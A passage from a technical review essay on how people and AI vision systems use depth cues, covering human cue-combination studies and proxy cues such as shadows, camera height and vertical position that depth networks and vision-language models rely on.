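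In the best models, people also responded with an average of random draws. Their responses varied more when they had not touched the ball. If they had always chosen the most probable distance, their responses would have varied less without touch, because the estimate would have depended more on the prior, which is the same on every trial. By the strict standard of the ideal observer, random draws are a second departure from the optimum, since they add avoidable noise.

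People also underused touch in a second task, which suggests that the odd position of the fingertip does not fully explain the underuse in the first. This evidence is less direct, however, because the 2011 study inferred the noise in touch from the same responses that the models had to explain, whereas the 2010 study measured it in separate trials. The researchers did check that the inferred values were plausible by comparing them with thresholds published by others.

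Battaglia and colleagues consider the question of whether people are "optimal" too crude. They would rather ask which cues people use, what they assume about the noise, and how they turn a posterior into a response. Asking these questions makes the Bayesian approach more informative but also harder to refute, because researchers can describe a person who neglects touch as an ideal observer with a mistaken belief about touch.

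### Averaging, switching or using the best cue

Even results that agree with reliability weighting may have another explanation. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, compares reliability weighting with two simpler rules, in which an observer either uses only the more reliable cue or switches between cues from trial to trial without combining them.

Switching between cues can produce the same average judgement as weighting them. If vision indicates a height of 58 mm and touch 52 mm, an observer who averages them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 will judge the height to be 56.8 mm. An observer who uses vision on 80 per cent of trials and touch on the rest will also give 56.8 mm on average. A shift towards the more reliable cue is therefore not enough to show that people combine cues. The decisive evidence is a gain in precision, and its size depends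 on how similar the cues are in reliability. The table gives the SD of the final estimate under each rule, assuming that the cues agree on average and that the switching observer uses each cue in proportion to its reliability.

| SDs of the two cues | Reliability weighting | Best cue only | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.37 |

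When one cue's standard deviation is four times the other's, an optimally weighted average of the two has a standard deviation only 3 per cent lower than that of the better cue alone. Few experiments could detect a difference that small.

Scarfe applied this reasoning to the thresholds that Ernst and Banks had published. At three of the four noise levels, people's thresholds with both senses look the same as their thresholds with the better one alone. The two rules make clearly different predictions only at the second-highest noise level, where sight and touch were almost equally reliable. The threshold there favours combination, but it comes from four people, and the original article includes no statistical test of the difference and no explanation of its error bars. The study is still good evidence that people change how much they rely on each sense as noise increases, but it is weaker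 evidence that they gain all the precision they could.

Biased cues can also mislead experimenters. If an experimenter raises one of two equally reliable cues by 3 mm, a 3 mm downward bias in the other would cancel the effect on the combined judgement, and the experimenter might conclude that people had ignored the change. In most studies, researchers assume that cues are unbiased, because nobody can directly observe a person's internal estimates.

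According to Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, many studies with larger groups have made a different mistake by comparing the group's performance with both cues to its performance with each cue separately. If half the group has an SD of 1 with vision and 2 with touch, and the other half has the reverse, the average SD is 1.5 for each sense. If everyone just uses their own better sense when both are available, the average falls to 1, and the group seems to have reduced its noise by a third although nobody has combined the cues.

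In simulations of people who never combined cues, Scheller and Nardini found that this comparison could produce false evidence of combination up to 100 per cent of the time. Comparing each person with their own best cue kept the rate below 5 per cent. They found that most published studies, including Ernst and Banks's, had used the flawed comparison. The number of positive studies is therefore less persuasive than it seems, though this doesn't show that their conclusions are wrong, because the error rate depends on how much people differ in which cue is best for them.

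### Depth judgements that no average explains

The criticisms so far concern whether experiments can detect averaging, but Kemp and colleagues reported judgements that averaging the tested cues cannot produce. Eleven people, three of them authors, looked at rippled surfaces between 2.5 and 15 mm deep and adjusted a wavy line on the screen until its width matched the depth they saw. The depth cues were a polka-dot pattern with some shading, binocular disparity, or both.

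Surfaces looked deeper with both cues than with either cue alone, whereas a weighted average would lie between the two single-cue estimates. Domini's Vector Sum model predicted this result. The researchers measured how steeply perceived depth rose with true depth for each cue, then used the model to calculate how steeply it should rise with both. The predictions used no adjustable parameters and were correct to within about 4 per cent on average, but they were less accurate for individuals, with a correlation of 0.79.

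In a second experiment, eight of the same people judged which of two surfaces was deeper. They could detect smaller differences with both cues than with one, as both theories predict. If combining cues reduces noise, people's settings of the wavy line in the first experiment should also have varied less when both cues were present, but they did not. However, converting a depth into the width of a line is itself imprecise, and the noise this adds could hide an improvement in the underlying estimate.

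Bayesians reply that people's estimates also include cues that the screen is flat. In their third experiment, Kemp and colleagues made these flatness cues more reliable, which should have reduced perceived depth if people were averaging them in, but perceived depth did not fall. They also cite earlier work in which a textured cylinder looked equally deep with one eye or both, although only viewers using both eyes would have had disparity as evidence that the screen was flat.

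These results are a serious problem for the standard model, in which people average unbiased estimates and have no relevant prior. A Bayesian explanation could add an internal prior for flat surfaces, which the third experiment would not have changed. It would also have to assume that the cues are biased, because people overestimated depth in five of the six combinations of cue and viewing distance. The Vector Sum model predicts the combined judgement from the single-cue judgements without either assumption.

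The two sides have partly been measuring different things. Experiments that support reliability weighting usually ask people to compare two objects. If both objects look 20 per cent too deep, people can still match them perfectly, so the experiment won't detect the bias. Asking people to match an object's depth to a line on the screen can reveal it. The ideal observer model has therefore been much better at predicting how judgements shift and how finely people discriminate than at predicting how deep a surface looks.

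### Differences between people, and between old and new cues

Two recent studies avoided the statistical trap by comparing each person's performance with that same person's performance on their best single cue. Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026), in *Learning new perceptual skills*, tested 78 people. On each trial, a square appeared at two simulated distances in turn, and people said whether the second was nearer or farther. The familiar cues were disparity and image size. The new cue was the pitch of a sound, which rose with distance for some people and fell for others. Everyone trained for about an hour (336 trials) to learn how the pitch related to distance.

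On average, people were more precise with disparity and size together than with their best single cue, and their precision did not differ significantly from the optimum. This result supports reliability weighting more strongly than many older studies do, because the sample was large and the comparison was sound. However, only 52 of the 70 people in this analysis gained from having both cues. Some of the other 18 may have switched between cues, although random measurement error would also make some people who combine cues appear not to combine them.

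Adding the new sound to disparity did not improve the group's precision. Of 63 people, 31 improved and 32 did not. Chance alone could produce a similar split, so the 31 were not necessarily combining the cues. Repeated measurements suggested that the differences between individuals were stable, which is better evidence that some people did combine them.

The same people did change how much they relied on disparity and sound as disparity became noisier. They also became less precise when the sound contradicted the relation they had learned. They had clearly learned what the sound meant and took some account of its reliability. Scheller and colleagues point out that both effects could come from switching between the cues, the ambiguity Scarfe had identified. An hour of training may therefore be enough for someone to use a new cue sensibly without merging it with an old one.

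Judgements of weight gave a similar result. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, Kristiansen, Scheller and colleagues (2025) asked thirty people to compare jars of sand by looking at them, holding them or both. Twenty-four were more precise with both cues than with their better one, but the group as a whole fell short of the optimum. In a further experiment, the angle of lines printed on each jar indicated its weight. After about an hour of training, thirty people could judge weight from the lines roughly as well as from holding the jar, but having both cues did not make them more precise.

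The shortfall with the familiar cues might again reflect a lack of trust, since the amount of sand in a jar indicates its weight only if the sand is equally dense each time. Kristiansen and colleagues did not test that explanation. An hour can be long enough for people to combine a new cue with an old one. Kristiansen and colleagues and Scheller and colleagues both cite earlier experiments in which people briefly trained on an echo-like sound became better at judging distance when they could use it together with vision, though the gain was smaller than the optimum.

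### How people acquire cues and assumptions

People learn the priors they use as well as the meanings of cues. In the interception task, the distances and sizes people expected closely matched the range the experimenters had chosen. Battaglia and colleagues found that people's expectations were about right on average on the first day and narrowed towards the true range over the following days.

New experience can change even an assumption with a lifetime of support. Shading alone does not reveal whether a patch is a bump or a dent, because a bump lit from above looks like a dent lit from below. People usually assume that the light comes from above. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (2013) describes how Adams and colleagues tried to alter this assumption in 2004. They first measured where each person assumed the light came from. Then they let people touch the shapes, and made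 the bumps and dents they felt consistent with a light source 30 degrees away from that direction. When people later judged shapes by sight alone, their assumed light direction had moved significantly towards the new one. *Learning what to expect* contrasts this with chickens raised under light from below, which interpreted shading just as other chickens did.

Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010) reported in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback* that visual feedback, like touch, can retrain the assumption that light comes from above. Long experience outside the laboratory may have a similar effect. *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity* (2024) compared novices with experts who work with aerial photographs in which the light comes from below. The experts had a weaker bias towards light from above, and some had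 the opposite bias. However, the comparison involved only about a dozen people, the difference was barely significant, and the experts may have differed from the novices before they took up the work.

In these cases, people learned something true about the scenes in front of them. They can also learn to use a signal that has no natural connection with what they are judging. Vision scientists call this cue recruitment, and Haijiang and colleagues demonstrated it in 2006. *Absence of Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals* (2010) describes it as a form of classical conditioning, the process by which a dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell.

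A typical experiment uses a rotating object that could be turning either way. During training, the experimenter makes the direction clear with a cue that people already trust, such as disparity, and pairs each direction with a new signal. For example, objects in the upper half of the screen might always turn left and those in the lower half right. The experimenter then removes the disparity. If people now tend to see an ambiguous object turning left when it is in the upper half, they have learned to use location as a cue. In the terms used for networks, location is a proxy cue, since it predicts the direction only because of how the experimenter arranged the training examples.

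People do pick up arbitrary correlates, and these can change what they see, but some work better than others. *Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals after Training with Low Information Stimuli* (2014) lists signals that experimenters have successfully trained people to use, including location, direction of movement, surface texture, the colour of the light, the shape of the object and the viewer's own actions. Location and direction of movement usually have a stronger effect than shape. The 2010 study paired the direction in which an object turned with extrinsic signals, which are not part of the object itself. It used sounds, spots and swirling dots, and none of them influenced the direction people saw. In the 2014 study, extrinsic signals did influence what people saw, after training with stimuli that carried little information. A fixed barrier to learning such signals is therefore unlikely,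 and the result suggests that the training conditions matter.

The standard test for recruitment uses objects whose direction of rotation is otherwise ambiguous, so it shows that a learned signal can determine which direction people see, but not that the signal would overrule disparity if the two disagreed. A person could have recruited location as a cue and still make no mistakes with ordinary objects, which usually provide better evidence.

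Children seem to learn what a cue means well before they can combine it efficiently with others. Scheller and colleagues summarise developmental research in which the ability to combine cues for greater precision, and to adjust their weights, often matures only after the age of 8 to 13, depending on the senses and the task. Younger children can use each cue separately but do not yet get the full benefit of having both.

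One possible reason is that the brain has to mature, and another is that children need years of experience to learn which signals go together. Training adults on a new cue helps separate these explanations, because adults have mature brains but no experience of the cue. Adults who learned the meaning of a pitch or a line angle in an hour gained no precision from it as a group, which suggests that maturity alone is not enough. The earlier successes with echo-like sounds suggest that a few hours of experience can be enough for some cues.

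## Which cues depth-estimation networks use

Researchers can study a depth-estimation network much as they study a person, by changing one cue at a time and recording how the depth estimate changes. Van Dijk and de Croon did this in 2019, when they knew of no earlier work on what such networks had learned. They first tested MonoDepth, a network trained on the KITTI road scenes, then repeated their main tests on three others. The four networks differed in design and training method, but all had learned depth from driving scenes.

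### Cars pasted into road scenes

The researchers cut cars and a few other objects out of KITTI images and pasted them into other KITTI images where the road was empty. Each object started at its original size and position, which counted as a relative distance of 1. They then simulated moving it away in steps of 0.1, up to a relative distance of 3. In one set of images, both the object's size and its vertical position changed with distance, as they would on a real road. In each of the other two sets, only one of them changed.

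The table applies this design to the car from the worked example, which is 30 m away, when its relative distance doubles.

| What changes | Height of the car's image | Contact point below the horizon | Distance from size | Distance from ground contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and position | 18 px | 19.8 px | 60 m | 60 m |
| Position only | 36 px | 19.8 px | 30 m | 60 m |
| Size only | 18 px | 39.6 px | 60 m | 30 m |

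When both position and size changed, three of the networks estimated the relative distance roughly correctly and the fourth overestimated it. When only position changed, all four networks' estimates still changed with it, with modest errors. When only size changed, none of the estimates changed, so the networks would have put the car in the last row at about 30 m however small it became.

Changing the car's size alone had no measurable effect on MonoDepth's estimates, but they varied more when its size failed to change with its position, so size still played some role. People responded differently in an experiment by Sousa and colleagues that van Dijk and de Croon cite. A cube's image size influenced how far away participants judged it to be, even though they did not know its true size and could see how high it lay in their view.

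The experiment does not show why the networks ignored size. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that the training images may have varied too little. The design of convolutional networks could also be the reason. They apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they respond similarly to a pattern wherever it appears, but not when its size changes.

### When the camera tilts

A network that relies on ground contact could find the horizon in each image, or it could always assume the horizon is where it usually was in training. On a flat road, the ground-contact relation gives 1/Z = y/(fY), so inverse distance decreases linearly up the image and reaches zero at the horizon. Van Dijk and de Croon fitted this line to the road in MonoDepth's output to find the implied horizon.

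They compared it with the true horizon, which they calculated from laser measurements. The slope between the two was 0.60, where 1 would mean the network fully tracked the horizon and 0 would mean it used a fixed one. But the horizon moved by only about 10 pixels in either direction in these images, and errors in the laser-based values could have lowered the slope. The researchers therefore simulated larger tilts by cropping each image at seven heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, and found a slope of 0.71. The other three networks also underestimated the shift, and all four underestimated sideways tilt.

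If the camera tilts down by 0.8 degrees, the point where the car at 30 m touches the road moves up by about 10 pixels, from 39.6 to 29.6 pixels below the usual horizon. A network that made no correction would put the car at 1,188/29.6, or about 40 m. Correcting for 60 per cent of the shift would give 33.4 m, and correcting for 71 per cent would give 32.4 m. The error grows quickly with distance. For a car at 60 m, the same shift gives 121 m with no correction and 75 m with a 60 per cent correction. A car's nose dips when it brakes, so the error can make the car ahead seem farther away during braking, when its distance matters most.

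These figures are based on the assumption that the network corrects an object's distance as fully as it corrects the road's. The researchers did not report a slope for objects, but they confirmed that the tilt changed the network's distance estimates for obstacles.

Despite the size-distance ambiguity, the network could often avoid this error by using the horizon or the converging edges of the road, which reveal the tilt. People can make a related mistake. Van Dijk and de Croon describe work by Ooi and colleagues, who used prism glasses to shift what people saw. People judged distance from an object's angle below eye level, where they expected the horizon to be, rather than from its angle below the visible horizon.

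### Objects without a shadow

MonoDepth often failed to judge the distance of objects that were absent from its training data, although a network that relies on ground contact should manage this for any object on the road. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into road scenes, the depth map showed flat road where the objects were.

The researchers looked for the feature that these objects lacked. Removing all colour from the images raised the average relative error only from 12.4 to 13.0 per cent, so the feature was not colour. Painting every object in the flat average colour of its class raised the error to 24.4 per cent, which suggested that patterns of light and dark mattered. Objects did not need a familiar shape, since the network detected black triangles and placed them according to their lowest point. It also detected a car whose middle was missing, but when the researchers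 removed the bottom edge, only the car's sides remained in the depth map, as two thin objects.

The researchers then varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge in 60 scenes. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the estimated distance to within 10 per cent of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not have this effect, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. When the researchers added a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, but only the part of the fridge below the gap between its doors.

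Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, so the shadow is a proxy cue for an obstacle. A picture of a car in an empty sky doesn't make its distance clear, but a fridge on a road is plainly visible, so a network that misses the fridge has made an error. Ordinary KITTI test images would seldom reveal this error.

### Newer networks

Mortimer and Wünsche (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the pasted-object tests on DPT, which uses a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of an image to one another. DPT relied less on ground contact than MonoDepth did, and it detected the fridge with or without a shadow. Size alone still had no effect on its estimates. The improvement may not be due to the transformer, because DPT had trained on a large mixture of datasets before its final training on KITTI.

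Other work suggests that at least one modern transformer-based network does use relative size as a cue. Fischer, Ødegård and colleagues describe the evidence, a study of artificial scenes with cylinders of different sizes, in *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation*. In their own experiments, they tested two versions of Depth Anything, a general-purpose depth network, by blacking out parts of 110 underwater photographs and measuring how the rest of the depth map changed. The estimate for a region depended on both the region itself and much of the surrounding scene. A single contact point is therefore probably not enough to explain these networks' estimates, although a black patch is itself an unusual object that could affect the output.

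*DepthCues* (2024) trained small probes on the internal activity of 20 vision models to test whether it contained the information needed for tasks based on human depth cues. Models with better probe results also tended to estimate depth better. Unlike the test with pasted cars, though, probes show only that a network contains the information, not that the information affects its depth estimates.

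More varied training does not remove the dependence on the camera's position. Suppose a developer moves a network from a car with a camera 1.65 m above the road to a van with a camera 2.4 m above it. An object 30 m away now touches the road 57.6 pixels below the horizon. A network that still used the old height would put the object at 20.6 m. *CHARM3R* (2025) shows that when the camera height changes, the depth a network estimates directly and the depth calculated from the ground err in opposite directions. Its proposed system averages the two, so part of the error cancels.

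### Unknown focal lengths and transparent surfaces

Liu and colleagues list unknown focal lengths among the main reasons metric depth is harder to estimate than relative depth. Even a known focal length becomes wrong if someone crops and enlarges the picture.

Suppose a user crops the picture with the car at 30 m to its central half and enlarges the crop to the original size. The car is now 72 pixels tall and touches the road 79.2 pixels below the horizon. The focal length has doubled to 1,440 pixels, so the correct distance is still 30 m. A network that kept using 720 pixels would get 15 m from both the car's size and its contact with the road, so comparing the two cues would not reveal the mistake. *Zoom In, Scale Out* (2026) finds that current metric depth models make this kind of error, treating digital zoom as if the camera had moved closer.

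The original camera would also record exactly the same enlarged picture if the whole scene were squashed to half its length along the line of sight. Widths and heights would stay the same, but the car would be half as long and 15 m away. To choose between the two explanations, an observer has to know how things are usually shaped, such as how long a car is compared with its width. If nothing in the picture has a familiar shape, no observer could tell the two explanations apart from that picture alone.

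Developers deal with the problem in two main ways. One is to require the user to supply the focal length. Metric3D, for example, converts its training data to a single standard camera and uses the real focal length to convert its depth estimates back. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) describes a related network, DepthVLM, that instead rescales each picture to give it a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The car's 36-pixel image becomes 50 pixels tall, and 1,000 × 1.5/50 gives the correct 30 m.

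Other networks estimate the camera's properties from the picture. Depth Pro predicts the field of view, the angle that the picture covers from side to side, and calculates the focal length as

f = 0.5W / tan(field of view / 2),

where W is the picture's width in pixels. A picture 1,240 pixels wide with a focal length of 720 pixels covers about 81.5 degrees. If the network predicted 70 degrees, the focal length would come out as 885 pixels, and every distance would be 23 per cent too large. *Depth Pro 2* (2026) scores focal-length estimates by how many images have errors below 25 and 50 per cent. Even a 25 per cent overestimate would move the car from 30 m to 37.5 m. Scale remains a weakness in practice, and *What the Averages Hide* attributes most failures of current metric depth models in everyday scenes to it.

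Glass creates another kind of ambiguity, because a pixel can show both a window and the building behind it. Both distances are correct, but a depth map stores only one distance per pixel. In *One Scene, Two Depths*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 3,161 photographs of transparent surfaces, marked two points in each, and recorded which point was nearer on the glass and which was nearer in the background. The two answers conflicted in 1,378 photographs, so a single depth map could be right about both layers in at most 56.4 per cent of the collection.

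Leading networks differed in which layer they reported. For some, filtering the picture to emphasise fine detail switched the output to the other layer without retraining. Together, the ordinary and filtered outputs of the large version of Depth Anything V2 were right about both layers in 75.5 per cent of photographs. The network could therefore extract information about a layer that its usual output left out. A benchmark that accepts only one layer would count some of these valid answers as errors.

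### Comparing the errors of networks and people

Showing people the same picture as a network is another way to separate the limits of the picture from the faults of the network. In *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) analysed the answers of 742 people, who estimated the distance in metres to marked points in 654 photographs of indoor scenes, with eight points in each photograph. They compared these estimates with measured distances and with the outputs of 64 networks.

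People's errors followed a pattern. Across all the photographs, the average judgement was close to

2.37 × Z^0.543 − 0.81,

where Z is the true distance in metres. The exponent is below 1, so judged distance grows more and more slowly. By this formula, people judge a point 1 m away to be at about 1.6 m and a point 8 m away to be at 6.5 m. Vision scientists call this depth compression.

Kubota and Fukiage then allowed each photograph its own distortion:

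judged distance ≈ aZ^0.543 + cx + dy + b.

Here, a stretches or shrinks all depths, and b moves everything nearer or farther. The terms in x and y are shears, which tilt the scene by changing each point's depth according to its horizontal and vertical position in the photograph. People's judgments showed no consistent sideways tilt, but the vertical tilt was large. They judged a point at the bottom of the picture to be about 4 m nearer than a point at the top that was at the same true distance.

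The formula accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the averaged judgements, compared with 47 per cent for compression alone. It fits this well partly because it has four adjustable numbers for only eight points in each photograph. The remaining errors averaged about 0.2 m and were partly consistent across groups of people.

The vertical tilt fits a more general tendency to judge higher points as farther away. In *Depth estimation in real-world scenes*, Trescakova, Adams and colleagues (2025) showed people outdoor scenes for 17 to 267 milliseconds and asked which of two marked points was farther. People consistently favoured the higher point. This assumption is reasonable outdoors, but not for points on a ceiling. The deep networks in the study were less accurate than people, and the gap was widest when height in the picture didn't indicate which point was farther. People evidently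 made better use of other cues than the networks did.

Most of the indoor networks that Kubota and Fukiage tested also compressed depth, though less than people did. The networks' vertical tilt was usually in the same direction as people's but much smaller, and in some networks trained on KITTI it was reversed. Kubota and Fukiage compared the errors directly using a partial correlation, which measures how similar two sets of judgements are after removing what the true distances explain. It was about 0.81 between two groups of people, but 0.15 to 0.2 between people and most networks, and the highest value for any network was about 0.4.

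Networks resembled one another more than they resembled people. Among the 31 that gave distances in metres, the average similarity was 0.42 between networks and 0.19 between networks and people. Both people and networks made large errors on mirrors, windows and ceilings, where pictures often contain little reliable evidence of depth. Errors that networks share only with other networks are more likely to come from their training. Nearly all the networks trained on the same indoor dataset were more accurate than people, while those trained mainly on outdoor scenes tended to be less accurate.

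*Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (Kubota and Fukiage, 2025) later extended the comparison to 69 networks and added 652 road scenes from KITTI. About 1,500 people judged each set of pictures, with 16 points per picture. The researchers first corrected every answer for overall scale and shift, then compared the remaining pattern of errors within each picture.

On both sets of pictures, networks of intermediate accuracy were more similar to people than the most accurate networks were. The most accurate networks made errors similar to one another's, despite differences in design and training. In their 2026 conference talk, *Benchmarking Human and DNN Biases in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kubota and Fukiage reported that similarity to people rose until networks were about as accurate as people and then fell, more sharply for road scenes than for rooms.

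The most accurate networks may exploit cues specific to one dataset, while people may use rules that work in many settings. Comparing their errors cannot confirm this, because two observers can make similar errors while using different cues. Networks that made human-like errors on indoor scenes also did not reliably do so on road scenes. The correlation between their similarity to people in the two settings was only 0.28.

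### Flat pictures that look three-dimensional

A painting on a pavement can have the perspective and shading of a deep hole. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 3,000 scenes with such illusions, including paintings on walls and floors, printed pictures, videos on screens, holograms and mirrors. Their test set contains 617 real images with depths measured by a laser-based camera, and covers only the paintings, pictures and screens.

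Each method was scored by converting depth into disparity between the images from two cameras. The table gives the percentage of pixels with a disparity error of more than two pixels.

| Method | What it receives | Pixels with a large error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | One image | 87% |
| Depth Pro, with scale and shift corrected from the true depths | One image | 45% |
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 61% |
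| VGGT | Several views | 53% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Two images | 24% |

Correcting the scale and shift removed almost half of Depth Pro's large errors, so those errors came from the overall scale of the scene rather than the painted depth. RAFT-Stereo did much better than the single-image networks because it matches points between two views, and a flat painting shifts between views as a flat surface does. VGGT can also compare views but still made large errors on more than half of the pixels. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards the cues in single images. If so, VGGT made too little use of the differences between views.

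Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, examined how much the surrounding scene helps networks estimate depth. They collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that give an impression of depth, and marked the surface carrying each illusion. They then compared a network's depth estimates for the full photograph with its estimates for close crops that removed some or all of the surroundings.

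The main score measures false relief. For three neighbouring depths p, q and r, the quantity p − 2q + r is zero when depth changes steadily, as in 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 m. For a bump such as 5.0, 5.4 and 5.2 m, it is −0.6. The score combines the largest of these values from the full and cropped views, so a lower score means a smoother surface. An edited version of the pictures without the illusion scored about 54. On the illusions, the large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995, Depth Pro 649 and the large version of the original Depth Anything 495. A higher score does not necessarily mean a deeper phantom hole, because the calculation first rescales the depths within each marked surface.

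Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because a crop that shows only a painted hole can be nearly identical to a crop of a real one and could fool any observer without further information. The full photograph often contains evidence against the illusion, such as the edge of the painting or a person standing on it. Neither study tested people on the same pictures, so it is unclear how often they would have used that evidence to judge the depth correctly.

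Nguyen and colleagues also retrained Depth Anything V2 to flatten the marked surfaces and leave the rest of each picture unchanged. Its score fell from 995 to 59. On Yao and colleagues' test images, which it had not trained on, the share of pixels with large errors fell from 61 to 27 per cent, close to the result for stereo matching. Those images therefore contained enough information for a single-image network to do much better.

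However, a low score for false relief does not by itself show that a network estimates depth better. When the researchers retrained the network's main image-processing stage without their safeguards, the score fell even further, to 28, but the network identified the nearer of two points in ordinary pictures only 59 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. With the safeguards, it was right 96 per cent of the time. Even that version might have learned to flatten anything that looks like street art, which would be a new proxy cue. The researchers have not yet tested it on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, where the relief is real.

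## Vision-language models when size, position and depth disagree

MonoDepth used a car's vertical position in the image, not its size, to estimate its distance. Vision-language models also rely on vertical position when asked which of two objects is nearer, and this rarely lowers their scores on ordinary tests. Two studies from 2026 measured this reliance and then searched the models' internal activity for better information about depth.

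### Benchmarks that reward one rule

The rule that the higher object is farther away gives the right answer to 80.9 per cent of the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench and the wrong answer to 10.7 per cent. Min and colleagues found a similar skew in the 3D part of CV-Bench, another collection of questions about photographs, where the rule is right for 60.5 per cent of questions and wrong for 10.8 per cent. In the remaining questions, the vertical centres of the two objects differ by less than 5 per cent of the image height.

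Every model did better when the rule was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give about 25 per cent on EmbSpatial-Bench, which has four options per question, and 50 per cent on CV-Bench. RoboRefer is a small model for robots, trained on more than 20 million spatial examples, and Qwen3-VL-235B is by far the largest model in the table.

| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench, rule right | EmbSpatial-Bench, rule wrong | CV-Bench, rule right | CV-Bench, rule wrong |
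|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 74.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 75.5 | 55.4 |
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 93.1 | 75.4 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 | 59.7 | 98.9 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 98.1 | 90.8 |

This weakness barely affects a model's overall score. If a model's accuracy fell by 30 points on the EmbSpatial-Bench questions that contradict the rule, its score on all the depth questions would fall by only about 3 points.

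The gap shows that the models use vertical position, but not that they use it too much. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, checked how often another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, followed the rule on CV-Bench. It did so in 84.9 per cent of the cases where the rule gave a clear answer, exactly as often as the rule was right. The model therefore made as many errors on questions that contradict the rule as on questions that fit it. Because more than five times as many questions fit the rule, the error rate was more than five times as high on those that contradict it. An observer who sensibly combined vertical position with other, imperfect evidence would also do worse on those questions.

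### A tunnel that separates height from depth

Photographs contain many depth cues at once, so Min and colleagues built a set of artificial scenes called SpatialTunnel. Each picture shows two objects on the inner surfaces of a square tunnel, with the camera pointing straight along it. An object can move between the floor, walls and ceiling without changing its distance from the camera.

Suppose the camera from the earlier examples, with a focal length of 720 pixels, is 1 m from both the floor and the ceiling. A point on the floor 8 m away appears 90 pixels below the centre of the picture, and one 4 m away appears 180 pixels below it, so the farther point is higher in the picture. If the nearer point is moved to the ceiling at the same distance, it appears 180 pixels above the centre, and the farther point is now lower.

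The researchers paired each of 16 positions around the tunnel for one object with each of 16 for the other, and rendered each pair 12 times with different shapes, colours, sizes and lighting. They asked four yes-or-no questions about each of the 3,072 pictures, varying which object was named first and whether the question used "closer" or "farther". The score is the average probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

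Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower. A score well below 0.5 means vertical position biased the model towards the wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.95 and 0.88, so the largest model was still biased but usually answered correctly.

Min and colleagues also tested commercial models, since replaced by newer versions, and scored only their final answers. GPT-5.2 answered 67 per cent of questions correctly when the farther object was higher and 55 per cent when it was lower. In reasoning mode, where it works through a problem before answering, these figures rose to 98 and 92 per cent. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 91 per cent when the farther object was higher and 93 per cent when it was lower. A vision-language model therefore need not rely strongly on vertical position.

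### What more spatial training changes

Min and colleagues tested whether more training removes the bias by training three models on a further 80,000 to 2 million examples from five spatial datasets. The table shows the percentage-point gap between accuracy when the rule is right and accuracy when it is wrong, before this training and after 2 million examples. For SpatialTunnel, the gap is the difference in score multiplied by 100.

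| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench | CV-Bench | SpatialTunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 28.6 → 25.8 | 17.7 → 18.3 | 7.8 → 7.3 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 21.9 → 19.6 | 34.4 → 3.4 | 3.3 → 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.1 → 36.9 | 20.1 → 8.2 | 41.6 → 29.5 |

Min and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the bias intensifies with more data. The gap often grew at intermediate amounts of training. After 80,000 examples, for instance, NVILA's gap on EmbSpatial-Bench had almost doubled, to 42.2 points. But after 2 million examples, most gaps were smaller than before any extra training.

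The gap alone can also be misleading. Qwen's gap on CV-Bench shrank because its accuracy fell from 75.5 to 62.0 per cent on questions that fit the rule, but only slightly on the others. NVILA's gap in the tunnel was small at first because its answers were near random. After training, the gap was larger, but NVILA did much better in both cases, scoring 0.88 when the farther object was higher and 0.75 when it was lower.

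Apparent size gave a similar result. In a second set of tunnel scenes, the researchers kept both objects at fixed distances while enlarging the farther one and shrinking the nearer one. Before extra training, Molmo's score fell from 0.61 to 0.55 as size went from agreeing with depth to contradicting it. Training on 2 million examples made the model more accurate but also more dependent on size, and its score then fell from 0.89 to 0.64.

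Cui and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off in SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that other developers had trained on spatial tasks. It was 8 points more accurate than the original on CV-Bench questions about left, right, above and below. On 64 depth questions where the height rule gives the wrong answer, it scored 45.3 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent for the original. This set is small, but the overall improvement did not reveal this decline.

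### Directions inside the model

Min and colleagues then tested whether a model's internal activity could predict how well it performs when the rule fails. At each layer, a model represents every piece of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers. The researchers took the vector at the end of a question, did the same for the question with its two objects swapped, and subtracted one vector from the other. Both questions concern the same picture and objects, so the difference should mainly reflect the change in the relation, such as from "far" to "close".

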